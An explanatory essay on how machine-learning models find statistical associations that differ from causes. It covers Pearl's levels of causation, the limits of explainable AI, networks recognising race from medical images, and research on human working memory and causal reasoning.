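# Machine-learned correlations and human causal reasoning

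## Association, prediction and cause

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a program to records of past cases so that it can predict new ones. The patterns it finds are statistical, meaning that some things tend to occur together. They can involve hundreds or thousands of variables, more than anyone can keep in mind. The reviewer, the person who decides whether to act on the output, usually wants more than these correlations, and needs to know what causes what in order to change something.

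Someone who rents a penthouse apartment probably earns a lot, so housing can help a model estimate pay, but renting a penthouse does not raise a person's salary. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) used this example to test how explanations of an AI system's predictions shift people's causal beliefs. Participants advised a friend, Tom, who wanted to earn more. The list of factors included the penthouse as a likely effect of high pay, a degree as a plausible cause, and an office plant as neither. Tešić and Hahn made up the list for the experiment, so the example is an illustration rather than a finding about rents.

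Two variables are associated, or correlated in the broad sense, when knowing one changes the probability of the other. A causal claim is that changing one variable would change the other. Living in a penthouse is associated with higher pay, but moving into one does not cause a person's pay to rise.

### What a learner looks for

In supervised learning, the usual way to build a prediction model, the learner receives past cases, each with input variables called features (here degree, sector and housing) and a known outcome (here salary). It searches a large family of functions from features to outcome and keeps the one with the smallest prediction error. Developers then test that function on cases they held back. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) describes what an ideal search would find. If the developers penalise squared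 errors, the best function returns the average outcome among cases with the given features. If they penalise absolute errors, it returns the median, and if they only count right and wrong answers, it returns the most probable outcome. All three can be computed from the probability of the outcome given the features. None of these goals requires a feature to be a cause of the outcome, and an effect of the outcome can lower the error as well as a cause can.

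The same authors give an example with real data from Portuguese schools. A straight-line model predicts a student's mathematics grade, on a scale from 0 to 20, from the grade in Portuguese. Each extra point in Portuguese is associated with 0.77 more points in mathematics (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). A neural network given all the students' recorded attributes reduces the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9. Neither model shows how much extra Portuguese lessons would raise a student's mathematics grade. Records on more students would narrow the confidence interval, but that would only make the estimate of the association more precise.

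A model can even predict better by getting the causes wrong. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, splits the expected squared error on a new case into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the part of prediction error that no model can remove. Bias comes from using the wrong formula, and variance comes from estimating the formula from a limited sample. Someone testing a causal theory wants as little bias as possible, while someone making predictions wants the lowest total error and may accept some bias to reduce variance. If a true cause has a weak effect and the sample is small, the estimate of that effect may be so imprecise that leaving the cause out lowers the total error. Tešić and Hahn similarly point out that regularisation, the common practice of penalising complicated models, can drop real causes or shrink their weight. So whether a model includes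 a feature is poor evidence of whether that feature has an effect in the world.

### Where associations come from

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that when two events go together more often than their separate probabilities would imply, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. (*Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the condition as p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B).) To these possibilities Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, add selection, and in any finite dataset there is also luck. That makes five sources for an association between X and Y:

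- X causes Y. An advanced degree may lead to better-paid work.
- Y causes X. High pay leads to the penthouse.
- A confounder, meaning a common cause, affects both. Rich parents might pay for ski trips and also know the right employers, and then skiing would predict salary.
- The selection of cases ties them together. Suppose a firm hires only people with a strong degree or long experience. Any employee without the degree must have the experience, so the two are negatively associated among the staff, even if they are unrelated among the applicants.
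- Chance. Take 20 cases, a yes/no outcome that is a coin flip, and 1,000 features that are also coin flips. About 21 of those features will match the outcome in 15 or more of the 20 cases.

More data of the same kind helps rule out only associations that arise by chance. A feature set by coin flips could match three quarters of the outcomes in 20 cases, but it almost certainly won't in 2,000. An association that comes from a confounder, or from the way a firm hires, remains however large the dataset is.

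Quantities that rise over time are a difficult case for Reichenbach's common cause principle. Bread prices in Britain and the sea level in Venice have both risen, but nobody thinks either affects the other. Philosophers disagree about whether this refutes the principle or only shows that ordinary measures of correlation mislead when both series have a trend. On either view, reviewers have reason to be wary of causal claims based on such correlations.

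### Seeing a value and setting it

Ordinary probability notation can't distinguish between observing that someone lives in a penthouse and giving them one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl added notation that can. P(Y given X) is the ordinary conditional probability, which is how probable Y is among cases where one observes X. P(Y given do(X)) is how probable Y would be after an intervention, meaning that someone set X from outside, whatever value it would otherwise have had. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) likens do(X) to a randomised experiment on X. This is a good comparison because if a coin flip decides who gets a penthouse, pay no longer influences who lives in one.

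*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives the example of a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. The shop may have records from periods when the price was that high, but customers may have chosen differently then because the market was different. Unless the shop can reproduce those conditions, the old sales figures don't show what would happen if it doubled the price now.

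### Three worlds with the same data

An example with invented numbers shows how far the two probabilities can differ. Let X be "rents a penthouse" and Y be "earns a high salary", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each is yes for half of the people. Y=1 for 82% of people with X=1 and for 18% of people with X=0. In 1,000 typical records, 410 people have both the penthouse and the salary, 410 have neither, 90 have only the penthouse and 90 have only the salary.

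Here are three worlds that would all produce these records:

- Forward world: X causes Y. A fair coin settles X. Then Y copies X with probability 0.82 and otherwise takes the opposite value.
- Reverse world: Y causes X. A fair coin settles Y, and X copies Y with probability 0.82.
- Common-cause world: a fair coin settles a hidden variable Z. X and Y each copy Z with probability 0.9, independently of one another. They agree when both copy correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both fail (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which again comes to 0.82.

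Now someone picks a person at random and gives them a penthouse, which is do(X=1). In the Forward world, Y copies the new value, so the person earns a high salary with probability 0.82. In the Reverse world, the coin flip has already determined the salary, so the gift doesn't change it and the probability of a high salary is 0.5. In the Common-cause world, Z is still a fair coin, so Y=1 has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

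| World | P(Y=1 given X=1) | P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) | Accuracy of the best guess from X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.82 | 0.82 | 82% |
| Reverse | 0.82 | 0.5 | 82% |
| Common-cause | 0.82 | 0.5 | 82% |

In the Common-cause world, neither X nor Y affects the other. Observing X=1 raises the probability that Z=1 from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes Y more probable too. Setting X=1 by hand gives no evidence about Z, because Z did not influence that value.

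The best predictor in every one of these worlds is the rule "guess that Y equals X". It is right 82% of the time on the cases that the learner used, on held-back cases and on a billion further cases from the same source. No accuracy figure separates the worlds. Pearl states the general point flatly: one cannot infer the effects of interventions from passive observation alone, "regardless of how big the data". It makes no difference either which measure of error the learner minimises, as long as the measure refers only to the observed data. (A theorem by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, makes this precise.)

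Recording Z improves prediction, since the best guess of Y then depends on Z alone and is right 90% of the time, but it does not show whether X causes Y. In a fourth world, a chain, X causes Z and Z causes Y, and each effect copies its cause with probability 0.9. The chain gives exactly the same joint probabilities for all three variables as the Common-cause world, but in the chain setting X=1 makes Y=1 with probability 0.82. To choose between the two, an analyst needs something that is not in the table, such as an experiment or the knowledge that Z happens before X. This is why Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) say in *Causal Inference* that their subject requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis.

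Whether this matters depends on what the reviewer wants to do. A company that wants to send a brochure to high earners can use penthouse living to find them equally well in all of these worlds. Tom, who wants a raise, needs P(Y given do(X)), and the predictor's estimate of that is wrong in two of the three original worlds. The company's approach also works only while the pattern holds, and the association will weaken if people start renting penthouses to look rich.

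### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions like these into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers P(Y given X), such as what a doctor can learn about a disease from a symptom. Doing covers P(Y given do(X)), such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. Imagining covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised learning on the level of seeing and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the results, on the level of doing. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) keeps supervised learning on the level of seeing.

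Imagining is harder than doing, and even a perfect experiment can leave a question about what would have happened unanswered. Pearl gives the example of Joe, who had two years of college and earns a certain salary, and asks what he would earn if he had finished. In the Forward world, a similar question is whether a person with X=1 and Y=1 would still have had Y=1 without X. One possibility is that 18% of people have a hidden quirk that makes Y the opposite of X, while Y equals X for everyone else. This person would then lack the quirk, and their Y would certainly have been 0 without X. Another possibility is that each person has two independent dispositions, one that determines Y when X=1 (yes with probability 0.82) and one that determines it when X=0 (yes with probability 0.18). In that case, this person's Y would still have been 1 with probability 0.18. A randomised trial of any size would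 give the same results in both cases.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

In the salary experiment, some of Tešić and Hahn's participants read that if Tom had rented a penthouse apartment, the AI system would have predicted a higher salary for him. This statement is true within the story, and it is even causal, but it describes the system. Anyone can change the housing entry and run the model again, and the output will change. In all three worlds, switching the input of the rule "guess that Y equals X" from 0 to 1 switches its prediction from 0 to 1. But setting X outside the computer affects Y only in the Forward world.

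A reviewer who asks "why?" about a prediction may want to know why the model produced it or why the world is that way. Methods of explainable AI (XAI), which explain the outputs of models too complicated to read directly, address the question about the model. Afroogh and colleagues, severe critics of the field, say that by default XAI "explains the model, not the world". Their example is LIME, a tool that fits a simple model around a single prediction to show which features mattered. If LIME marks age as important in a loan decision, that does not show whether age affects creditworthiness, stands in for some other variable, or matters only because the data contain the bias of past decisions.

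A feature can matter a great deal to a model even if it has no association with the outcome. Suppose a credit score is the sum of a person's reliability and some effect of age, and age by itself is unrelated to default. A model that subtracts the age effect from the score recovers the reliability, so it needs age to predict well. An explanation that ranks age highly is then correct about the model, but knowing only a person's age would not change the probability of default. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

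Models can still be used to learn about the world. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish auditing a model from using it for scientific inference. An auditor is sceptical and checks the model against known facts or legal norms, and may care how it behaves on combinations of inputs that never occur. A scientist who has come to trust the model wants to learn about the thing it models. They argue that the scientist can do this with suitably designed methods, but only for questions about association. Getting from an explanation to a cause therefore takes two steps. The first, from the model to an association in the world, depends on how well the model fits and on the method of explanation. The second, from the association to a cause, needs the outside information that was missing from the three worlds.

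A feature attribution explains a prediction by giving each feature a share of it. When features are correlated, there are competing methods for calculating the shares. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that no single method is best, because the choice depends on whether the user wants to describe the model or the data. They tried two methods on credit risk and biological discovery, and a different one did better in each.

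Afroogh and colleagues accept that defenders of XAI may never have set out to explain the world, but they think the field's vocabulary suggests otherwise. Doctors and managers who receive "reasons" and "decision factors" will tend to take them for causes. Researchers make the same mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists statements from published applied papers, including the claim that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard attribution method supports such a statement without strong further assumptions about how the data were generated.

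## How learning systems find patterns that people cannot see

A program that only looks for associations can find ones that no reviewer would notice, partly because there are far more combinations than a person can remember. A form with 30 yes/no questions, which is short for a hospital or a bank, has 435 pairs of questions and 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible answer profiles. Records on a million people would leave more than 99.9% of those profiles empty, so the program can't look up what happened to people who gave exactly the same answers. It has to build its prediction from parts of the profile that many people share.

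### From features to a prediction

The simplest way to combine many features into a prediction is a weighted sum. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes/no outcomes, the program multiplies each feature by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. To find good weights, it compares its predictions for past cases with what happened and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the weights barely change. Thirty yes/no questions then require 30 weights and a constant, instead of a table with about a billion entries, one for every combination of answers.

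A weighted sum misses interactions, where the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on another. Suppose two drugs each cure an illness but cancel each other out. Half of the patients take drug A, and half of each group take drug B, so only the patients on exactly one drug recover. The recovery rate is 50% with or without drug A, and the same is true of drug B. Anyone who checks the drugs one at a time will conclude that neither matters. A decision tree can represent the pattern by splitting the patients by drug A and then splitting each group by drug B, which gives four groups, each with a clear outcome. Tree-building programs can still miss the pattern, because they usually choose the split that helps most immediately, and here neither drug helps as a first split. Growing hundreds of trees on random parts of the data, as a random forest does, gives the program more chances to find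 the pair.

An image has many more raw features, and each is nearly meaningless alone. A chest X-ray reduced to 224 by 224 pixels still has 50,176 of them. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how a deep neural network, a model with many successive layers of calculation, processes such an image. Each layer transforms the numbers from the layer before. The second-to-last layer produces a list of features, and the final layer computes a weighted sum of them. This model also ends with a weighted sum, but it learned the features during training and they have no names, so a developer can't look up whether one of them stands for fluid in the lungs, the patient's age or the make of the scanner.

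A model this flexible could get its training cases right by memorising them, so developers test it on cases held back from training. Glocker and colleagues divided 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients into 76,205 for training, 12,673 for choosing between versions of the model and 38,240 for the final test. They kept each patient's images in the same set, because otherwise the network could do well on the test by recognising patients from the training set. A stricter test uses images from a different hospital.

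### A thousand weak cues

Many features predict an outcome only weakly on their own. Suppose a feature matches a yes/no outcome in 52% of cases, where a coin toss would match it in 50%. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 4,900 cases. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need about a working year to see that many, and would have to keep count throughout.

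Now take 1,001 cues of this kind, assume that each is right or wrong independently of the others, and go with the majority:

- Expected number of correct cues: 1,001 × 0.52 ≈ 520.5
- Standard deviation: √(1,001 × 0.52 × 0.48) ≈ 15.8

The majority is wrong only when 500 or fewer cues are right, which is almost 1.3 standard deviations below the expected number. This happens about 10% of the time, so the majority vote is right about 90% of the time.

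Logistic regression can do the same with weights. If yes and no are equally common, the ideal weight for each cue is the logarithm of 0.52/0.48, or about 0.08. One cue alone raises the probability of a yes from 50% to 52%. If 521 cues point to yes and 480 to no, the surplus of 41 cues raises the probability to about 96%.

This calculation assumes that the learner already knows which way each cue points. In practice it has to learn this from past cases, but it needs far fewer than the researcher does. With 1,001 past cases, it gets the direction right for about 90% of the cues, and a vote that uses these directions is still right about 84% of the time on new cases. In the same 1,001 cases, about three quarters of the cues would fail the significance test. A model can therefore predict well from cues that a researcher testing them one at a time would mostly have discarded.

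The vote's accuracy depends heavily on the cues being independent. Suppose the 1,001 cues are really 11 identical copies each of 91 different cues. Each cue has only 10 duplicates among the 1,000 others, but the vote's accuracy drops from 90% to about 65%. If all the cues are copies of one another, it is 52%. Adding cues doesn't always help. If something influences all the cues slightly, so that whether one is right has a correlation of 0.01 with whether any other is, the vote's accuracy stays at roughly 65% however many cues are added.

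Real cues overlap heavily (neighbouring pixels usually show the same tissue), so the 90% figure is at the upper end of what a simple vote can achieve with cues of this strength. A learner that fits its weights jointly can sometimes benefit from correlations between cues, as the credit model did when it used age to correct the score.

### Race and sex in medical images

Medical images provide the best-known cases of a program finding something that experts do not see. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Glocker and colleagues write that the networks could accurately predict a patient's sex, age, smoking and blood pressure from these photographs. Clinicians do not normally determine a person's sex this way.

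Four years later, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to recognise patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one. They used chest X-rays from two public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and one from Emory University. Each collection has more than 220,000 images from more than 50,000 patients. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve). For Black patients, this is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient who is not Black. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

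They then checked whether known differences between the groups could account for the result, by predicting race from those differences without any image:

| What the model receives | AUC for recognising Black patients |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, tested on the same collection | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-ray, tested on a different collection | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
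| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| All mammograms from one examination | 0.81 |
| Breast density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

(The abstract gives 0.61 for breast density, but that is the figure for density and age together.)

They also held some of the differences constant. Among patients with similar body mass, the AUC for X-rays stayed between 0.92 and 0.99, and among X-rays with no recorded disease it was 0.94. But when they trained a network on a dataset with the same distribution of diseases in each group, the AUC was only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding cases, so part of the drop may come from having less training data rather than from disease.

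These controls do not rule out body composition or a combination of many weak cues. Body mass index is calculated only from height and weight, while an X-ray also shows where on the body the fat is, so the index could give a weak result even if body composition matters. And if four recorded differences together reach 0.65, a larger number of unrecorded ones could go much higher, because weak cues add up. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of these and other features might be part of the explanation.

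The researchers mostly failed to locate the signal for race in the images. When they filtered out the coarse structure until the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, the networks still recognised race. *Reading Race*, the 2021 preprint of the study, reports AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89 for White patients with some filters that keep only a middle band of detail. The networks did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels. Covering the regions that seemed most important to the network lowered the AUC, but not below 0.67.

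In most cases, predictions from one ninth of the image were almost as accurate as predictions from all of it. If the information came from a thousand independent cues spread evenly over the image, keeping only a ninth of them would lower an AUC of 0.97 to about 0.73. It seems more likely that much of the same information is present nearly everywhere in the image.

Radiologists do no better than chance at identifying a patient's race from medical images, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, a report on removing identifying details from such images. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a large general-purpose X-ray model encodes significantly more information about race than board-certified radiologists do. Glocker and colleagues note that radiologists can't do this task, or at least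 haven't been trained to. A network, by contrast, trains on tens of thousands of X-rays labeled with the patient's race.

### What the networks pick up

The follow-up studies partly explain the result. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict patients' sex and race from echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. They used 99,909 videos from Stanford for training and tested the network at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. It recognised sex with an AUC of 0.85, but race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71, depending on the group. A list of the patients' other illnesses alone was enough to distinguish White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62.

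Then they changed the mix of men and women in the data. When half of the patients in each racial group were men, the AUC for White against non-White was 0.57. As they moved towards a dataset in which every White patient was a man and every other patient a woman, it approached 0.84, the AUC for sex itself in this experiment. Changing the age mix had a similar effect, with the AUC for race approaching 0.85. Changing the racial mix, by contrast, barely affected the AUC for sex, which stayed between 0.81 and 0.83.

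Duffy and colleagues call sex a confounder, though it is not a common cause of race and the image. Sex is correlated with race because of how the cases were selected, and the network gets its score for "race" by detecting sex. The experiment shows that this can happen and how much it can raise the score, but not that it happened with the X-rays, where age, sex, disease and body build together gave a score of only 0.65. Duffy and colleagues say they can't extend their finding to other kinds of images.

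In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of a heart MRI scan a network uses to distinguish Black from White people. They used scans from 218 Black and 218 White participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, matched by age and sex. The network distinguished the two groups with 95.9% accuracy from the full image. Accuracy fell to 55.4%, close to chance, when they cropped the images tightly around the heart, but was still 91.3% when they blurred the heart and kept everything else. The network therefore relied mostly on parts of the image outside the heart.

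Heat maps of the regions that mattered most to the network were consistent with this. The strongest region was the heart in only 6% of the test images. It was another part of the body, such as the fat under the skin, in 42%, and an image artefact, a false pattern that the scanning process creates, in 50%. Some of these artefacts are faint echoes of the skin and fat layers, so the artefact and body-part categories may overlap.

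The results call for caution because the test set had only 84 people. Lee and colleagues also report that accuracy fell from 96% to 55.4% when they matched the groups on body mass index, which would directly implicate fat. But the second figure may be an error, because it is identical to the one for the cropped images. Matching should also have had less effect, since the groups' average index differed by only 1.7 points, against a spread within each group of nearly 5.

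For chest X-rays, later work points to brightness and to the way staff take the picture. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) sums up two earlier results. Burns and colleagues could identify race from the number of pixels in each shade of grey, without using the pixels' positions. Lotter found that technical settings, such as the patient's position relative to the beam, contribute a great deal.

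Gichoya and colleagues argued against this kind of explanation because all patients in two of their collections went through the same locations and procedures. But practice can also vary within a hospital. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* reports that 60.5% of its frontal images from MIMIC-CXR, which all come from one medical centre, are portable X-rays. If staff use the portable machine more often for some groups than for others, its use becomes a cue to a patient's group.

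In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared X-rays that a race classifier had confidently labelled White or Asian, using language models to describe the differences. The top differences included implanted ports, the position of breathing tubes and how often the lungs looked normal, and few concerned anatomy. This evidence is weak because the classifier was only about 75% accurate, the describing system's top answer is correct in 47% of cases on its own benchmark, and the classifier may not have used the differences that the system described. In August 2026, *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) still described the exact mechanism as unclear.

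### Having the information and using it

All of these networks were trained to predict race or sex. A network trained to detect disease might contain the same information without using it. To adapt Glocker and colleagues' example of colours and shapes, suppose each object has two measurements. Their sum determines its colour and their difference determines its shape, and the sum and difference vary independently. A model that predicts colour needs both measurements. Somebody could then attach a new final layer to this model and read off the shape, even though the model doesn't use shape to predict colour. Researchers test a diagnostic network for race in a similar way, by freezing its learned features and training a new final layer to predict race from them. Success shows that the features contain information about race, but it is not by itself evidence that the diagnosis depends on that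 information.

When Sutariya and Petersen ran this test on a network for diagnosing chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the AUC for race was about 0.64, well below what networks reach when trained to predict race. On images from CheXpert it was 0.62. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the CheXpert figure to 0.59 but barely changed diagnostic accuracy, so part of the signal for race probably came from outside the lungs.

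Mammograms clearly contain information about race, but this seems to do no harm when a network rates breast density. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) trained one network to tell Black from White women, and it was right 86.7% of the time. Another network, which rated breast density, showed no substantial difference in accuracy between Black, White and Asian women, although it had seen no images of Asian women in training. This doesn't prove that the second network ignores race, but a difference in accuracy would have been the most obvious sign that it relies on race.

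A more direct method is to change the suspected feature and see whether the output changes. Ma and colleagues generate a second version of an X-ray in which, ideally, only the features linked to race are different, and compare the model's diagnoses of the two. On synthetic data, their method caught 96.1% of the biased models but also wrongly flagged 22.0% of the fair ones. Because the test intervenes on the model's input, it can show what the model depends on, but its reliability depends on how cleanly the generator separates race from everything else in the image.

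### Features that people do not perceive

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that ordinary image classifiers also rely on patterns that people don't perceive. They examined adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that people see no difference, but the model assigns them to a different category. They proposed that the change adds a real feature of that category, one that predicts well in the data although people don't notice it. Many researchers had previously regarded these errors as a kind of malfunction.

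In one experiment, researchers altered images so that a model would misclassify them, then labelled each image with the model's wrong answer. A dog that the model took for a cat, for example, was labelled "cat". To a person, the collection looked mislabelled. The researchers trained a new model only on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones, where it did far better than chance. The new model must have learned something about cats from pictures in which people see only dogs. This shows that images contain predictive patterns that people cannot see, and that these patterns carry over to images not used in training. The experiment did not address how much of a given medical model's accuracy comes from such patterns.

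### Too many, too weak or not perceptible

A pattern can be "beyond human capacity" in different ways, and what a reviewer can do about it differs too. With 435 pairs of answers, the problem is quantity. Anyone can understand one pair once a program has singled it out, as with the two drugs that cancel each other out. A cue that is right 52% of the time may be visible every day, but only a count over thousands of cases will show that it predicts anything. Pointing out such a cue doesn't help a reviewer much either, because when a model combines a thousand of them, no single one explains its output. When the picture no longer looks like an X-ray, or the change to the dog is invisible, a person can't see the pattern at all and can only learn about it by filtering, cropping or altering the image and checking how the model's output changes.

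The heart scans don't quite fit any of these. Fat under the skin is easy to see on an MRI scan, but a cardiologist studying the heart has no reason to look at it. Some of what seems like superhuman perception may be the use of visible details that people ignore, and here simply cropping the image exposed this. Being hard to see also doesn't make a pattern more likely to be causal. In the echocardiogram data, a different mix of men and women was enough to raise the score for race.

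## What people can hold in mind and how they infer causes

The two drugs that cancel each other out are an example of a two-way interaction. Psychologists have tried to find out how many interacting variables people can understand at once.

### Four variables at once

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science to interpret bar graphs of made-up data on everyday topics. All had experience with this kind of data. For each graph, they had to complete a verbal description by choosing the right wording. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, that difference between carrot and chocolate would depend on another variable, such as whether the cakes are iced. Every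 variable had two values, so each extra variable doubled the number of bars.

Graphs with more bars take longer to read, so the researchers compared one four-way interaction with two separate three-way interactions, giving both conditions 16 bars in total. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too, so they seem to have noticed the difficulty. University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes a typical comment about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

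A program can measure a five-way interaction by adding up 16 of the 32 bars and subtracting the other 16. People have to compare differences between differences while keeping the earlier comparisons in mind. According to *The Magical Mystery Four*, young adults can keep three to five meaningful items in working memory, which holds information while a person uses it. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, propose that working memory and reasoning have related limits.

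A different kind of puzzle gives a similar result. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* tested 215 students on a grid of four rows and four columns, in which each of four shapes can appear only once per row and column. The students had up to 12 seconds to work out which shape belonged in a marked cell, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. They were right 96% of the time when one row or column was enough, 90% when they needed a row and a column, and 60% when they had to combine several rows and columns.

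But people can handle more than this if they can break the problem up. In the same work, another 220 students put letters in order from statements such as "B < G" and "G > K", with no time limit and no notes. They averaged 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four, though the four-letter problems took over 60% longer. People can build an ordering one letter at a time, so they don't have to hold all four letters in mind at once.

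*Planning Following Stroke* calls this segmentation and describes a second way around the limit, chunking, which combines several variables into one. For example, speed is distance divided by time, but a driver only needs to read one number from a dial. However, the dial doesn't show how the speed would change if the distance or the time were different. Similarly, a reviewer can easily compare two patients' risk scores from a machine-learning model, but the scores alone don't show how they depend on age or blood pressure.

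Four may also be too generous an estimate for a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for. In *Reading a Graph Is Like Reading a Paragraph*, Boger and Franconeri (2024) showed people simple bar graphs for 15 seconds. Each graph contained something improbable, such as a child who got shorter with age or a burger that had more calories alone than with fries. With only four bars, 44% to 58% of viewers missed the oddity when the relevant bars were apart, compared with 0% to 32% when they were next to each other. The viewers could understand the relationship, but many never made the comparison. Only 20 or 30 people saw each graph, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the layout clearly mattered.

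### Experts against formulas

If people have trouble combining even a few variables, simple formulas should be able to compete with experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl examined this in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He distinguished clinical prediction, in which an expert judges each case, from statistical or mechanical prediction, in which a fixed rule such as a weighted sum turns the information about a case into a forecast. He found about 20 studies that compared the two, on questions such as who would succeed in training or return to prison. The formula did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

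By 1996, 136 studies had compared experts' predictions with mechanical ones. In *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*, Grove and Meehl concluded that the mechanical method was almost always at least as good. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) measured the difference in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Mechanical predictions about health and behaviour were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In many studies, then, the choice of method made little difference to accuracy, although a formula is usually cheaper than an expert.

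Most of these formulas were far simpler than a modern neural network and used only a handful of variables, so the amount of data doesn't explain why the experts did worse. They did worse partly because people are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their personality test scores. He fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each clinician's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses. For most of the clinicians, the formula was more accurate than the clinician it was fitted to. It used roughly the same weights as the clinician but always gave the same answer for the same scores.

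Meehl also described a case in which an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose the formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who hears about the leg will override the formula, even without data on how often people with broken legs go to the cinema, because they know what a broken leg does to a person. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) warned that clinicians who are free to override a formula tend to find too many exceptions, and may do worse than if they had always followed it.

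The studies compared predictions, so they don't show whether formulas or experts are better at finding causes.

### Small models of how things work

People looking for a cause often start with possible mechanisms rather than statistics. Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues (1995) told participants about events such as a traffic accident and let them ask questions to find out why each had happened. Participants mostly asked about possible mechanisms, such as whether the driver had been drinking. They less often asked what accidents are associated with, for example whether other people had accidents on that road or whether the same driver often had them. Knowledge of mechanisms also helps keep people from concluding that British bread prices raise the sea level in Venice, even if the two rise together.

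This knowledge doesn't have to be detailed, and people often overestimate how much of it they have. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants lowered their ratings after trying to write a step-by-step explanation of how each device worked.

Even young children can use a simple causal model. In experiments with a "blicket detector", a researcher puts blocks on a box that lights up and plays music for some of them, and tells the child that those blocks are blickets. In *Children's causal inferences from indirect evidence* (2004), David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Alison Gopnik showed three- and four-year-olds that the box lit up when blocks A and B were on it together. Then they put A on the box alone. In some trials the box stayed dark, and the children concluded that B was a blicket. In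 others it lit up, and most of the four-year-olds said that B was not a blicket, though the three-year-olds were less sure.

The children never saw B on the box by itself. The box always lit up when B was on it, whatever happened with A, so a learner that only counted how often it did so would rate B equally highly in both conditions.

A more sophisticated association learner makes the same mistake. In the model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, each block has a strength, and the strengths of the blocks on the box add up to a prediction. After each trial, the learner adjusts the strengths of those blocks in proportion to the prediction error. Suppose that both blocks start at 0, that the correct prediction is 1 for a lit box and 0 for a dark one, and that each adjustment is half the error:

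| What the learner has seen | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together light the box | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Then A alone lights it | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Or A alone leaves it dark | 0.25 | 0.5 |

B's strength doesn't change in the last step because B isn't on the box. But the four-year-olds changed their minds about B, even though they had learned something new only about A.

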